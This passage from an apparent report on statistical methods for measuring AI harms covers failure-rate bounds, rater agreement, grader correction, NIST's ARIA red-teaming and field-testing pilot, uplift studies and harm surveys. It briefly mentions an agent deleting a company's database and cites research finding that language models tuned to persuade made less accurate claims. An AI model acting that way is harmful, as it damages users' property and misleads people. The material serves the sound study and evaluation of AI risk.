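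For serious harms, the acceptable failure rate may be far too low for a normal benchmark to detect. Suppose a tester tries n times to make an image generator produce a prohibited picture and never succeeds. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of n trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

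After 200 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Testers could need this many trials to check compliance with the EU's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

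The trials must also be independent and resemble the use that the claim is about. Running 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 trials, but if failure depends mostly on the wording of the prompt, the upper limit on the failure rate for new prompts is closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

Concentrating on dangerous requests can reduce the amount of testing needed. If such requests make up 1% of all requests and a system handles 300 different ones without a failure, testers can infer that its failure rate on them is below about 1%, and that they add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. This shortcut requires good evidence about how common dangerous requests are, and it assumes that the other 99% of requests cause no failures. Users trying to defeat the safeguards also do not pick prompts at random. Once one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it, and the rate measured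 before release no longer applies.

A failure rate does not measure severity, so the Princeton University researchers recommend reporting the distribution of severity and the worst outcomes, such as an agent deleting a company's database, alongside the average.

### Agreement between raters

The calculations so far treat the grades as correct. Where people or AI models have to judge whether an answer is harmful, they often disagree, and the simplest measure of agreement, the percentage of answers they grade the same way, can be very misleading. Suppose two raters each read the same 1,000 answers and each mark 50 as harmful, but only ten answers are marked by both. They agree on 920 answers, or 92%, almost entirely because most answers are plainly harmless. Two raters who each marked 50 answers at random would agree on 90.5% on average.

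Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), in this case (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) explains which statistic suits which design. Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters, who can differ from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings and graded scales, on which a disagreement between 1 and 5 should count for more than one between 4 and 5.

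Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban selected the papers deliberately, so the proportion may not hold for the field. Caban also estimates that about 80% had missing, incomplete or unsuitable statistics, but this figure is less certain because the totals ranged from 61% to 84% when Caban and three AI models classified the papers separately. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system may be deployed or complies with regulation, and 0.67 for exploratory work. No law that applies to AI systems in general sets such a minimum.

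Even when raters agree perfectly, their scores can misrepresent the service that real customers get, because some evaluations use a language model to play the customer. Caban cites research in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The results were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

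When AI models do the grading, the result may also depend on which models are used. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three AI models rated how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. Their combined score had a reliability of 0.98 for claims about those three models only, and 0.93 when they were treated as a sample of capable AI graders in general. The combined score also correlated at 0.88 with the average of trained human raters. Good results on this one narrow task do not establish that AI graders can recognise discrimination or dangerous medical advice.

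Graders may also favour particular systems, for example because they like a certain style of writing. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding graders can reduce this error. Adding questions cannot, because each grader brings the same preference to every question. Suppose the preferences of individual graders typically move a system's score by two percentage points. With one grader, a difference of less than about 5.5 points between two systems could be due to the grader alone, even with unlimited questions. With four graders, this threshold falls to about 2.8 points.

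### Correcting for an imperfect grader

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can correct the total. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The flagged answers include the harmful ones it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

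Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an AI grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a chatbot's answers as harmful. The corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are harmful, and the grader flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 harmless answers, so nearly half of the answers it flags are harmless.

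The correction depends on the accuracy of the sensitivity and specificity estimates. If the 95% specificity comes from a check of 200 harmless answers, its confidence interval runs from about 92% to 98%. The corrected rate is then between 2.8% and 10.3%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other numbers. If the true specificity were 90%, all the flagged answers could be false alarms. The problem is worse for rare harms. A grader with 95% specificity would flag about 1,500 of 30,000 harmless answers, and people would have to review all 1,500 before a tester could claim to have found no failures. Low sensitivity also weakens such a claim. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, a tester needs 37,500 trials without a detected failure to support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate.

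*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, advises evaluators to compare automated graders' scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The sample should cover the groups that the evaluator wants to compare. If a grader wrongly flags polite answers more often in one dialect than in another, applying the same correction to both dialects will leave a difference that looks like discrimination by the chatbot. Human judgements are also imperfect. Where experts disagree about what counts as harmful, the formula gives the rate according to the experts who supplied the labels.

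### Who has to prove what

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. Suppose a regulator permits a failure rate of up to 1%. It could assume that the system complies and look for evidence that the rate is higher. Or it could assume that the rate is at least 1% and require evidence that it is lower. Using the conventional 5% level, the same results lead to different conclusions:

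| Trials | Failures | Evidence that the rate is above 1%? | Evidence that the rate is below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | No | No |
| 300 | 0 | No | Yes, narrowly |
| 1,000 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 20 | Yes | No |

The 100 clean trials don't show a violation, but the true rate could be almost 3%. A company could accurately report "no significant evidence of non-compliance" after these trials, or after only ten. When the test assumes compliance, a company benefits from testing as little as possible. If the true rate were 2%, twice the limit, a test with 100 trials would fail to establish a violation about 86% of the time. If the test instead assumes non-compliance, the company has a reason to test more, because it needs enough data to show that its system is below the limit.

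A conventional test without a significant result is inconclusive, as Luettgau and colleagues point out. For example, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, using a mixed model with a random effect for each paper. It reports no evidence of a difference between four of the models and a leading one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. To show that the four are as good as Gemini, the researchers would have had to decide how large a difference matters and then rule out anything larger.

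Statistics cannot determine whether a regulator should start by assuming that a system complies or that it fails. An authority that wants to fine a company would normally have to show a violation, and significance tests for hiring disparities likewise start from the assumption of equal treatment. Where a provider must demonstrate safety before a sale, it makes more sense to assume that the system fails until the evidence shows otherwise. This stricter approach keeps some acceptable systems off the market, especially those of small companies that can't afford thousands of trials. For minor harms, a regulator could exclude fewer acceptable systems by setting a higher limit or requiring less certainty.

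A strict limit can make a tiny difference in test scores decisive. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a company that sets its threshold for a dangerous capability at 25%, so that a score of 24.9% is treated as harmless and 25.1% as risky. They propose basing the decision on the probability that the system is over the limit.

### Questions that leak into training data

None of these calculations can detect that a model was trained on the test questions, as probably happened with the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Benchmark questions and answers are often public on the internet, which supplies much of the text used to train language models. Adding more published questions then only narrows the confidence interval around an inflated score. A model that can search the web during a test may also find the answers there.

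Keeping the questions private reduces the risk, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises doing so. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme based on this principle, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer models for NIST to test on them in a closed environment. In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) promises to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, and says it eventually wants hundreds of tasks.

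The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and its evaluation period opened in August. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they do not yet help a regulator concerned with hiring or credit. NIST warns in its *FAQs* on the programme that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks, and that its reports are not endorsements.

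Test questions are harder to keep secret when a developer will not hand over its model, because an outside tester then has to send them to the developer's own servers, where the developer could keep a copy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secured environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models.

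When a testing body withholds its questions, outsiders who want to challenge a result can't spot errors in the answer key or tell whether the test leaves out an important kind of harm. The body could allow some scrutiny by publishing a sample of the questions, releasing old ones after it stops using them, or letting independent experts inspect the full set under a duty of confidentiality.

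## Testing with human users

Evaluators write both public and secret benchmark questions in advance, but real users are less predictable. They ask vague questions, leave out facts the system needs, misread its answers and sometimes act on them. To study this, researchers have to give people a task, let them use the system and record what happens. Researchers have more control in these experiments than when they monitor a released system, because they choose the participants and the task.

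NIST tested AI applications with human users in a research programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all of them chatbots. NIST put them through scripted tests, attacks by human testers and everyday use. Trained annotators read the conversations, and NIST combined the results into a score.

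### Stand-ins for serious risks

The chatbots performed harmless tasks that each stood in for a more serious risk. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues explain these choices in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024).

| Scenario | Task | Risk it stands in for | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Easier access to dangerous information, for example about biological materials | Giving away an ending |
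| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits a person's diet | Worse performance for some groups of people | Recommending nuts to someone with a nut allergy |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip | False statements made with confidence | Inventing a landmark |

Each scenario had guardrails, rules on what the chatbot may and may not tell the user. A chatbot violates them if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. A TV chatbot that refused to discuss the series at all would therefore fail, though it would get a perfect score on a benchmark that rewards only refusals.

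NIST has used stand-ins for real-world uses for decades. Since 1996, for example, it has tested speaker recognition on recorded telephone conversations instead of in banks and call centres. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) defend the practice because it makes tests repeatable and gives every system the same challenge. It also lets volunteers attack a chatbot without learning anything dangerous if they succeed.

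The spoiler test may have poor predictive validity, because developers train models specifically to refuse help with weapons, while few have any reason to train them to withhold the plot of a sitcom. A chatbot that leaks spoilers may reliably withhold dangerous information, or the reverse. Researchers could justify the substitution by showing that chatbots that fail at one task tend to fail at the other, but seven applications are too few to show this. The design document leaves the validity of the scenarios for each round of evaluation to establish.

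### Scripts, attackers and everyday users

In *model testing*, a computer sends the chatbot a fixed script, and the only record is the resulting dialogue. The purpose is to confirm that the application does what its developer claims. The pilot's scripts had three prompts for the TV scenario, eight for meals and five for travel. One travel prompt was about how the best route would change for a friend in a wheelchair.

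In *red teaming*, people try to make a chatbot break its guardrails. NIST told its red teamers, for instance, to get the travel chatbot to give directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST recorded the dialogues, the red teamers' strategies, how many attacks they tried, how many they thought had worked and how much effort the attacks took.

In *field testing*, people use the chatbot for an ordinary purpose. Participants first had a practice conversation on any topic they liked. Then they planned a meal or a trip of their own, or asked about a series they wanted to watch, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. Afterward they answered a 13-item questionnaire that covered, among other things, whether the information was accurate and complete, whether the chatbot had revealed a spoiler or ignored a dietary restriction, and whether they trusted it. They also rated how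 likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, though these stated intentions may not match what they later did.

The questionnaires and the dialogues can contradict each other. A tester who has never visited Baltimore may accept an invented museum that an annotator with reference material would catch, but only the tester knows whether an answer was useful. Population surveys also miss problems, on a larger scale, because people cannot report a harm they have not noticed.

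Red teaming shows that a failure is possible and how someone can cause it, but attackers' success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the failure. Field testing can, with enough participants. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot's scores drew on the perceptions of 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers. One question the plan had set for field testing was whether what people encounter differs by demographic group. Suppose NIST had split the 19 into groups of nine and ten, and about half of each group had seen a spoiler. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 45 percentage points, so NIST could have detected only a very large difference. NIST had always intended the pilot to be much smaller than a full evaluation.

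### How annotators judged the dialogues

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues, as NIST (2025) records in the appendices to the pilot report. Under the design document's procedure, they had to pass a test before they began. They were not told whether a dialogue came from a script, a red teamer or a field tester, although an attack is often easy to recognise. For each dialogue, they first decided whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail. If it had, they assessed the content, the course of the conversation, and the chatbot's style and usefulness; otherwise, they assessed only usefulness.

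NIST published the guardrail labels before and after a step called calibration:

| Did the chatbot violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Calibration in ARIA is meant to settle disagreements between people, and it changes the number of labels, so it may not have overturned nearly three-quarters of the violations, as it first appears to have done. According to the design document, annotators regularly discuss ambiguous cases, and reviewers then try to resolve discrepancies by consensus in a formal review. If the reviewers cannot agree, they record the different answers separately instead of taking a majority vote.

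The 964 original labels average nearly two per dialogue. If two annotators found a violation in the same dialogue, they produced two "yes" labels, which a consensus would reduce to one. The 267 calibrated labels are also too few to cover all 508 dialogues, and the totals do not show which dialogues they cover. The totals therefore do not establish that 136 of the 185 original findings were mistakes.

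Percentages do not solve the problem, because they depend on which labels are counted. Violations fall from 29% of the original yes-or-no labels to 18% of the calibrated ones. But they make up 19% of all 964 original labels, and by that measure there is almost no drop.

The original labels remain important after calibration because agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa require independent judgements, and annotators who have just discussed their way to a consensus will naturally agree. The original labels also show how hard the task was. Annotators reached the guardrail question 741 times and were unable to answer it 111 times (15%).

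### The Contextual Robustness Index

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which has a structure that Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. The leaves are individual answers and annotations, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers mean more risk. Each node above them summarises the nodes below it, up to a single score at the root. The published trees cover one quality, "validity and reliability", which is roughly whether the application consistently does what its intended use requires.

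In the meal planner's tree, annotators' answers to five questions in model testing produced scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. Their average, 6.30, is the model testing score because no users took part. In field testing, the annotators' scores averaged 3.56. The testers' answers to five questions produced scores of 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, for which the tree uses the median, 2.03. Averaging 3.56 and 2.03 gives a field testing score of 2.80. Red teaming follows the same steps, but uses an average instead of the median, and scores 3.39.

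| Meal planner | Annotators | Users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | – | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| **Overall (highest)** | | | **6.30** |

Greenberg and colleagues give these rules in their description of the method, which averages across annotators and users within each type of test and then takes the maximum across the types. The scores for the other two published examples also fit the rules, apart from rounding.

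In the pilot, NIST chose which questions counted towards validity and reliability only after testing had ended. The score excluded the field testers' trust in the chatbot and their intention to act on its advice. NIST says future evaluations can choose the questions at the design stage, which would remove any suspicion that the results had influenced the choice.

### What the highest score hides

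Taking the maximum is cautious, because a good result in one type of test cannot cancel a bad result in another. But the meal planner would still have scored 6.30 if it had done just as badly with red teamers and field testers. Its developer could fix every problem these testers found without changing the overall score.

The maximum also tends to exaggerate risk when there is little data. If an application's true score is 4 in all three types of test, and chance typically moves each measured score by one point, the highest measured score will average about 4.8. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high model-testing scores came from small samples, so some of the least certain data in the tree determined its result.

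They offer three possible explanations for the gap between 6.30 and 2.80: users missed problems that annotators saw, the chatbot handles single automated prompts badly, or the script does not resemble real use. The first is probably not the main explanation, because the annotators also rated the chatbot much better with real users. On the five questions they answered for both types of test, their average was 6.30 for the scripted dialogues and 2.84 for the field dialogues. The script may be partly to blame, since some of its prompts begin with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense without an earlier exchange.

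The TV application showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing. The annotators' averages on the same five questions were close, at 2.29 and 2.88, so most of the difference comes from what NIST measured only in field testing. Testers' answers on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction each scored 5.00, the middle of the scale, while the question of whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers scored 0.0, the lowest possible risk. The testers' main reservation was that the chatbot had not been especially useful, but a reader who saw only the overall 4.29 might think it had given away plots.

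That result also depends on NIST's use of the median. The testers' five scores have a median of 5.00 and an average of 3.33. Had NIST used the average, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, and red teaming, at 3.55, would have set the overall score. Neither choice is wrong, but using the average would have lowered the overall score by 0.74 points and pointed the developer towards a different problem.

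Some of the annotation questions seem to distinguish poorly between applications. In field testing, the three examples scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information, and in red teaming all three scored 4.69. Such a question adds to every application's score without helping anyone choose between them.

NIST warns that comparisons between the three published examples are not meaningful, because each is a different application performing a different task. The meal planner's 6.30 and the TV application's 4.29 came from different prompts, guardrails and kinds of mistake. A fair comparison would put several applications through the same scenario and include a margin of error, which the trees do not provide. Each node passes a single number upwards, so the uncertainty caused by having few testers or divided annotators is lost. Greenberg and colleagues are considering bootstrapping, which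 recalculates a score many times from random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. For CoRIx, this could also show how often a different type of test would have produced the maximum.

### From a pilot to a method

A CoRIx score does not show that an application is lawful. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight, reporting or certification. NIST also sets no thresholds in its evaluations, so no score counts as a fail. The pilot plan barred participants from advertising that they had taken part.

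A regulator or a company could still use the method. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application in general terms, where the pilot report had described one evaluation that NIST ran. A hospital that followed the manual could test its own patient chatbot on the questions patients ask, without using television plots as a substitute for medical information. But the hospital would also be choosing the scenario, the guardrails and the summary rules for a product it wants to use, so an outsider would need to see all of these choices.

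### People with a model and the model alone

ARIA had no comparison group. Every field tester used a chatbot, so the pilot cannot show whether any of them planned a better meal than they would have with a cookbook. Researchers can answer that question with a controlled study, which gives some participants the AI system and others only the usual tools. If they assign participants at random, any difference in skill between the groups is due to chance, and ordinary statistical methods can account for it.

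The difference between the groups is often called *uplift*. Suppose people answer 40% of questions correctly without a model and 60% with one, an uplift of 20 percentage points. If the model alone answers 80% correctly, a benchmark would report only that figure, and readers couldn't tell from it how much the model helps people or how much of its ability they fail to use.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices extended access to several leading language models and compared them with a control group on computer-based tasks relevant to both beneficial and harmful biology. The novices with models did better than the control group on seven of eight benchmarks. They also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, except mainly on Humanity's Last Exam,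 a set of very difficult academic questions with short answers.

Participants with models were also significantly more confident on all the tasks, including those from the benchmark on which they did not outperform the control group. A questionnaire like ARIA's, in which people report whether they trust a chatbot and think it is accurate, could therefore show an improvement even if people performed no better.

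The comparison between people with and without the model matters most to a regulator worried about misuse, because it shows what the model adds to their abilities. The model's own score also matters if a user can hand over the whole task. The study tested work on a computer, so it does not show that the novices could have carried out the corresponding procedures in a laboratory. It also tested only the models available at the time, and stronger ones have since appeared.

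The finding also matters for human oversight, which the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. A person who checks a model's output may catch its mistakes, but may also overrule correct answers or ask for the wrong thing. Results from novices working on biology problems don't show how a trained radiologist or loan officer would perform with an AI system. To find out, a deployer would have to compare the professional alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases.

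Methods for such studies are not yet settled. NIST released a draft for public comment on 24 November 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

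## Surveys of people's experience of AI harm

Surveys are needed to find out what has happened to people in ordinary life, because experiments show only what people do with an AI system that a researcher has given them. A survey can establish whether people believe AI has harmed them, whether they knew an organisation was using it, how much they trust it and whether they would complain. Tests of the system cannot show any of this. But people can report only what they noticed, and they often misjudge what caused it.

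### Drawing and weighting a sample

Survey researchers first decide which population they want to describe, such as all adults in a country. They then need a sampling frame, the list or procedure they use to draw respondents. In a probability survey, researchers invite people at random, which allows them to calculate a margin of error. They can't do this for an online poll that anyone can join.

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used a standing panel recruited by random invitation. In October and November 2024, the institutes invited 5,650 panel members, and 3,513 (62%) took part. That rate excludes people who had earlier declined to join the panel. The 222 people interviewed by telephone included some who do not use the internet, but the institutes think they still reached too few people with weak digital skills.

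The institutes also tried to include extra people from groups that surveys often miss. The panel had only 353 Black members, so they invited all of them, and 198 answered. A percentage based on 198 people has a margin of error of up to about seven points, even before accounting for weighting.

Weighting corrects for groups whose share of the sample is smaller or larger than their share of the population. Suppose young people make up 20% of a sample but 40% of the population, and 10% of them report a harm, compared with 2% of everyone else. The overall rate is 3.6% before weighting and 5.2% after.

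Unweighted: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

Weighted: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

Each young respondent counts as two people (0.4/0.2) and each older one as three-quarters of a person (0.6/0.8). Unequal weights lose some precision, so 1,000 answers here are about as precise as 800 from a sample that needed no weighting. Statisticians call this ratio, 1.25, the design effect.

Weighting by age assumes that the young people who answered resemble those who did not. If young people with a bad experience were twice as likely to answer, the 10% rate reported among them would correspond to a true rate of about 5.3%. The rate for the whole population would then be 3.3%, and weighting would have made the estimate less accurate. Researchers can reduce this risk by not advertising the survey's subject. The Pew Research Center (2026), for example, put its AI questions in a larger survey.

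### What counts as a harm

The UK survey asked about four kinds of online harm that "may have been AI-generated". Respondents most often reported false information (61%), followed by financial fraud or scams (58%), deepfake images or videos (58%) and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). 67% had encountered at least one of these harms a few times and 39% many times, with some people in both groups. For each harm, at least 20% were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw.

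Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* summed this up as most of the public having "experienced an AI-related harm". The answers support a weaker claim, because someone who laughed at a deepfake of a politician could give the same answer as someone who lost their savings to a cloned voice, and nobody checked that AI was involved in either case.

Surveys can find far more people who have encountered a threat than people who were harmed by it. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 91% of the 4,682 US adults surveyed had encountered an attempted cyberattack or digital scam, while 17% had lost money, including the 7% who got it back.

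Survey results differ even on actual losses. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll, described in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), covered the same country within a few months of the Consumer Reports survey.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | What counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | March–April | Losing money to a digital scam or cyberattack | 17% |
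| Gallup | January–February | A scammer deceiving the person into losing money, at any time in adult life | 24% |
| AP-NORC | February | Losing money or personal information to a scam | About 30% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the surveys' definitions. Gallup's includes scams by post or telephone, and AP-NORC's includes people who lost only information. A regulator who quotes one of these figures therefore needs to quote the survey question too.

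A definition can also leave respondents unsure what to include. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports on a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey had 1,060 respondents, and 34% of those who used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Companions were defined as "digital friends or characters", which could include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the definition presented by Common Sense Media's Michael Robb excludes homework helpers. A teenager who uses one chatbot for both homework and company has to guess whether it counts. The 34% is also a share of users only, or about a quarter of all teenagers, and "uncomfortable" could describe a reaction to anything from a clumsy joke to a sexual advance.

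### Causes and unnoticed harms

Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked the 2,605 who use chatbots whether using them helps or hurts various parts of their lives. For relationships with other people, 15% said it hurts, 13% said it helps and 72% said neither. For happiness, 9% said it hurts and 16% said it helps.

These answers are opinions about causes. Someone may turn to a chatbot because their marriage is failing and later blame it for the failure, or may not notice that long evenings with a chatbot have driven friends away. Pew also asked only people who use chatbots, so the 15% leaves out anyone who stopped using them after a bad experience.

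Many people don't know when they are using AI. One in ten adults told Pew they were not sure whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results. The health research organisation KFF similarly says that many people may now get medical information from AI without looking for it.

Decisions that organisations make about people are even harder to study through surveys. Only 18% of the UK public had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of it being used to assess whether someone will repay a loan. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner did not ask about personal experience of such systems, because people would probably find it hard to say whether they had any. Rejected borrowers seldom know what led to the decision, and almost never know how the lender treated similar applicants.

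Low figures can conceal harm. Women in the UK survey reported fewer harmful encounters online than men. The institutes suggest that some women may have protected themselves by posting fewer photographs and opinions, a loss the question did not cover.

### False reports of rare harms

When a harm is rare, mistaken reports in a survey can outnumber true ones. Suppose an AI product has injured 0.5% of a population, and everyone injured reports it. Suppose 1% of the uninjured also report an injury because they misread the question, confuse two products or click the wrong box. Out of 10,000 respondents, 50 report a real injury and about 100 report one that did not happen. The survey then gives an injury rate of about 1.5%, three times the true rate.

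Better survey questions help more than a larger sample, which only makes a wrong figure more precise. Gallup defined a scam narrowly, asked about a fixed period (the calendar year 2025) and excluded people who reported a scam but then said no money was lost. Researchers can also ask which product was involved and what happened next, or check some of the answers against bank or medical records.

In Gallup's survey of 5,173 adults, 6% said a scammer had cheated them out of money in 2025, and 10% (472 respondents) said this had happened to them or someone else in their household. Respondents said 12% of the scams they described involved AI or a deepfake, so about 1.2% of all adults surveyed reported such a case in their household. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. They may also mistake a skilled human impersonator for AI. The survey doesn't measure which error is more common,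 so the 12% is best read as a measure of what victims suspect.

Rare large losses also make survey estimates of total losses imprecise. Gallup estimated total losses of about $68 billion by multiplying the adult population by the share who had lost money and by their average loss of $4,371. The 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. Even the lower figure is about twice the $16 billion in losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

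Population surveys can hardly measure some of the most serious harms, because people who have died cannot answer and people with delusions may not recognise their delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) instead draws on 185 reports, and its questionnaire for second-hand accounts includes a question about whether the writer is a parent, sibling or partner of the person affected. Such reports can show what the harm looks like and how it develops, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. The 15 reports that involve Character.AI, a popular companion service, also do not show whether it is safer or more dangerous than its competitors.

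### Panels that judge AI outputs

Developers also use survey methods in evaluations, asking a panel of people to rate a model's answers. Most then average the ratings or take a majority vote. This treats disagreement as error, although people may disagree because the same words affect them differently.

Averaging raters' judgments can hide the fact that most raters from a minority group found an answer harmful. Suppose a panel of 100 raters includes ten from an ethnic minority. If eight raters from various backgrounds object to one answer, and eight of the ten minority raters object to another, both answers score 8% harmful and a majority vote passes both. Recruiting a panel that matches the population does not solve this, because the largest group still dominates the average.

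The *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, contains individual safety ratings for 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated by more than 100 people from different demographic groups. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold their own conversations with 21 language models and score the replies. They linked the scores to each participant's background and stated preferences, and found that the models' ranking depended partly on whose scores they used.

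*PluriHarms* (2026) combines ratings of how harmful various prompts are with demographic and psychological data about the raters, who were recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Two people of the same age and ethnicity can have very different ideas of harm, and the psychological data may help explain why. The dataset covers only people's judgments of prompts, not model outputs, so a developer would need further ratings to judge a chatbot's replies. *PluriHarms* also warns that others could misuse the findings to stereotype individuals.

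Breaking results down by group requires many raters. In the example above, eight objections from ten people are compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 97%. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which researchers can estimate by showing people the same item twice. Once an evaluator has established that two groups really disagree, someone still has to decide whose judgement should count, and for what purpose.

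### Experiments within surveys

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different questions or experiences and compares their answers. It can establish causes, which ordinary surveys can't. For example, researchers could ask half of a sample about "online fraud" and the other half about "online fraud that may have been AI-generated", and measure how much the wording changes the answers.

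The same design can test whether AI changes people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and many then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared the ratings these participants gave afterwards with those of a control group.

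The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' effect by up to 51%, and different instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The participants had agreed to take part and gave a model their attention for several minutes, which voters may not do outside a study. A 16-point move on an opinion scale does not mean 16% of people would vote differently. To estimate the effect on an election, researchers would need to know how many voters have such conversations, whether other sources influence them in the opposite direction and how long the change lasts.

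The experiment's legal relevance is limited too. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Evidence that a chatbot changes opinions with false claims could support part of such a case, but an authority would still have to prove the other conditions, including the harm or its likelihood.

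### What a regulator can do with the answers

Surveys are well suited to estimating how many people a risk could affect. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses them this way to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to users who mention suicide or self-harm. It cites an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 reported using AI tools at least weekly for mental health support.

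Such a figure needs checking against others. In Pew's survey, 20% of chatbot users, or 10% of all adults, had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Even if all of those people were under 50, they would make up only about a fifth of that age group. "AI tools" is broader than "chatbots", and the samples may differ in other ways, but a regulator who multiplied a failure rate by the wrong figure could be off by a factor of two or more. Calculating a range from both figures would be safer.

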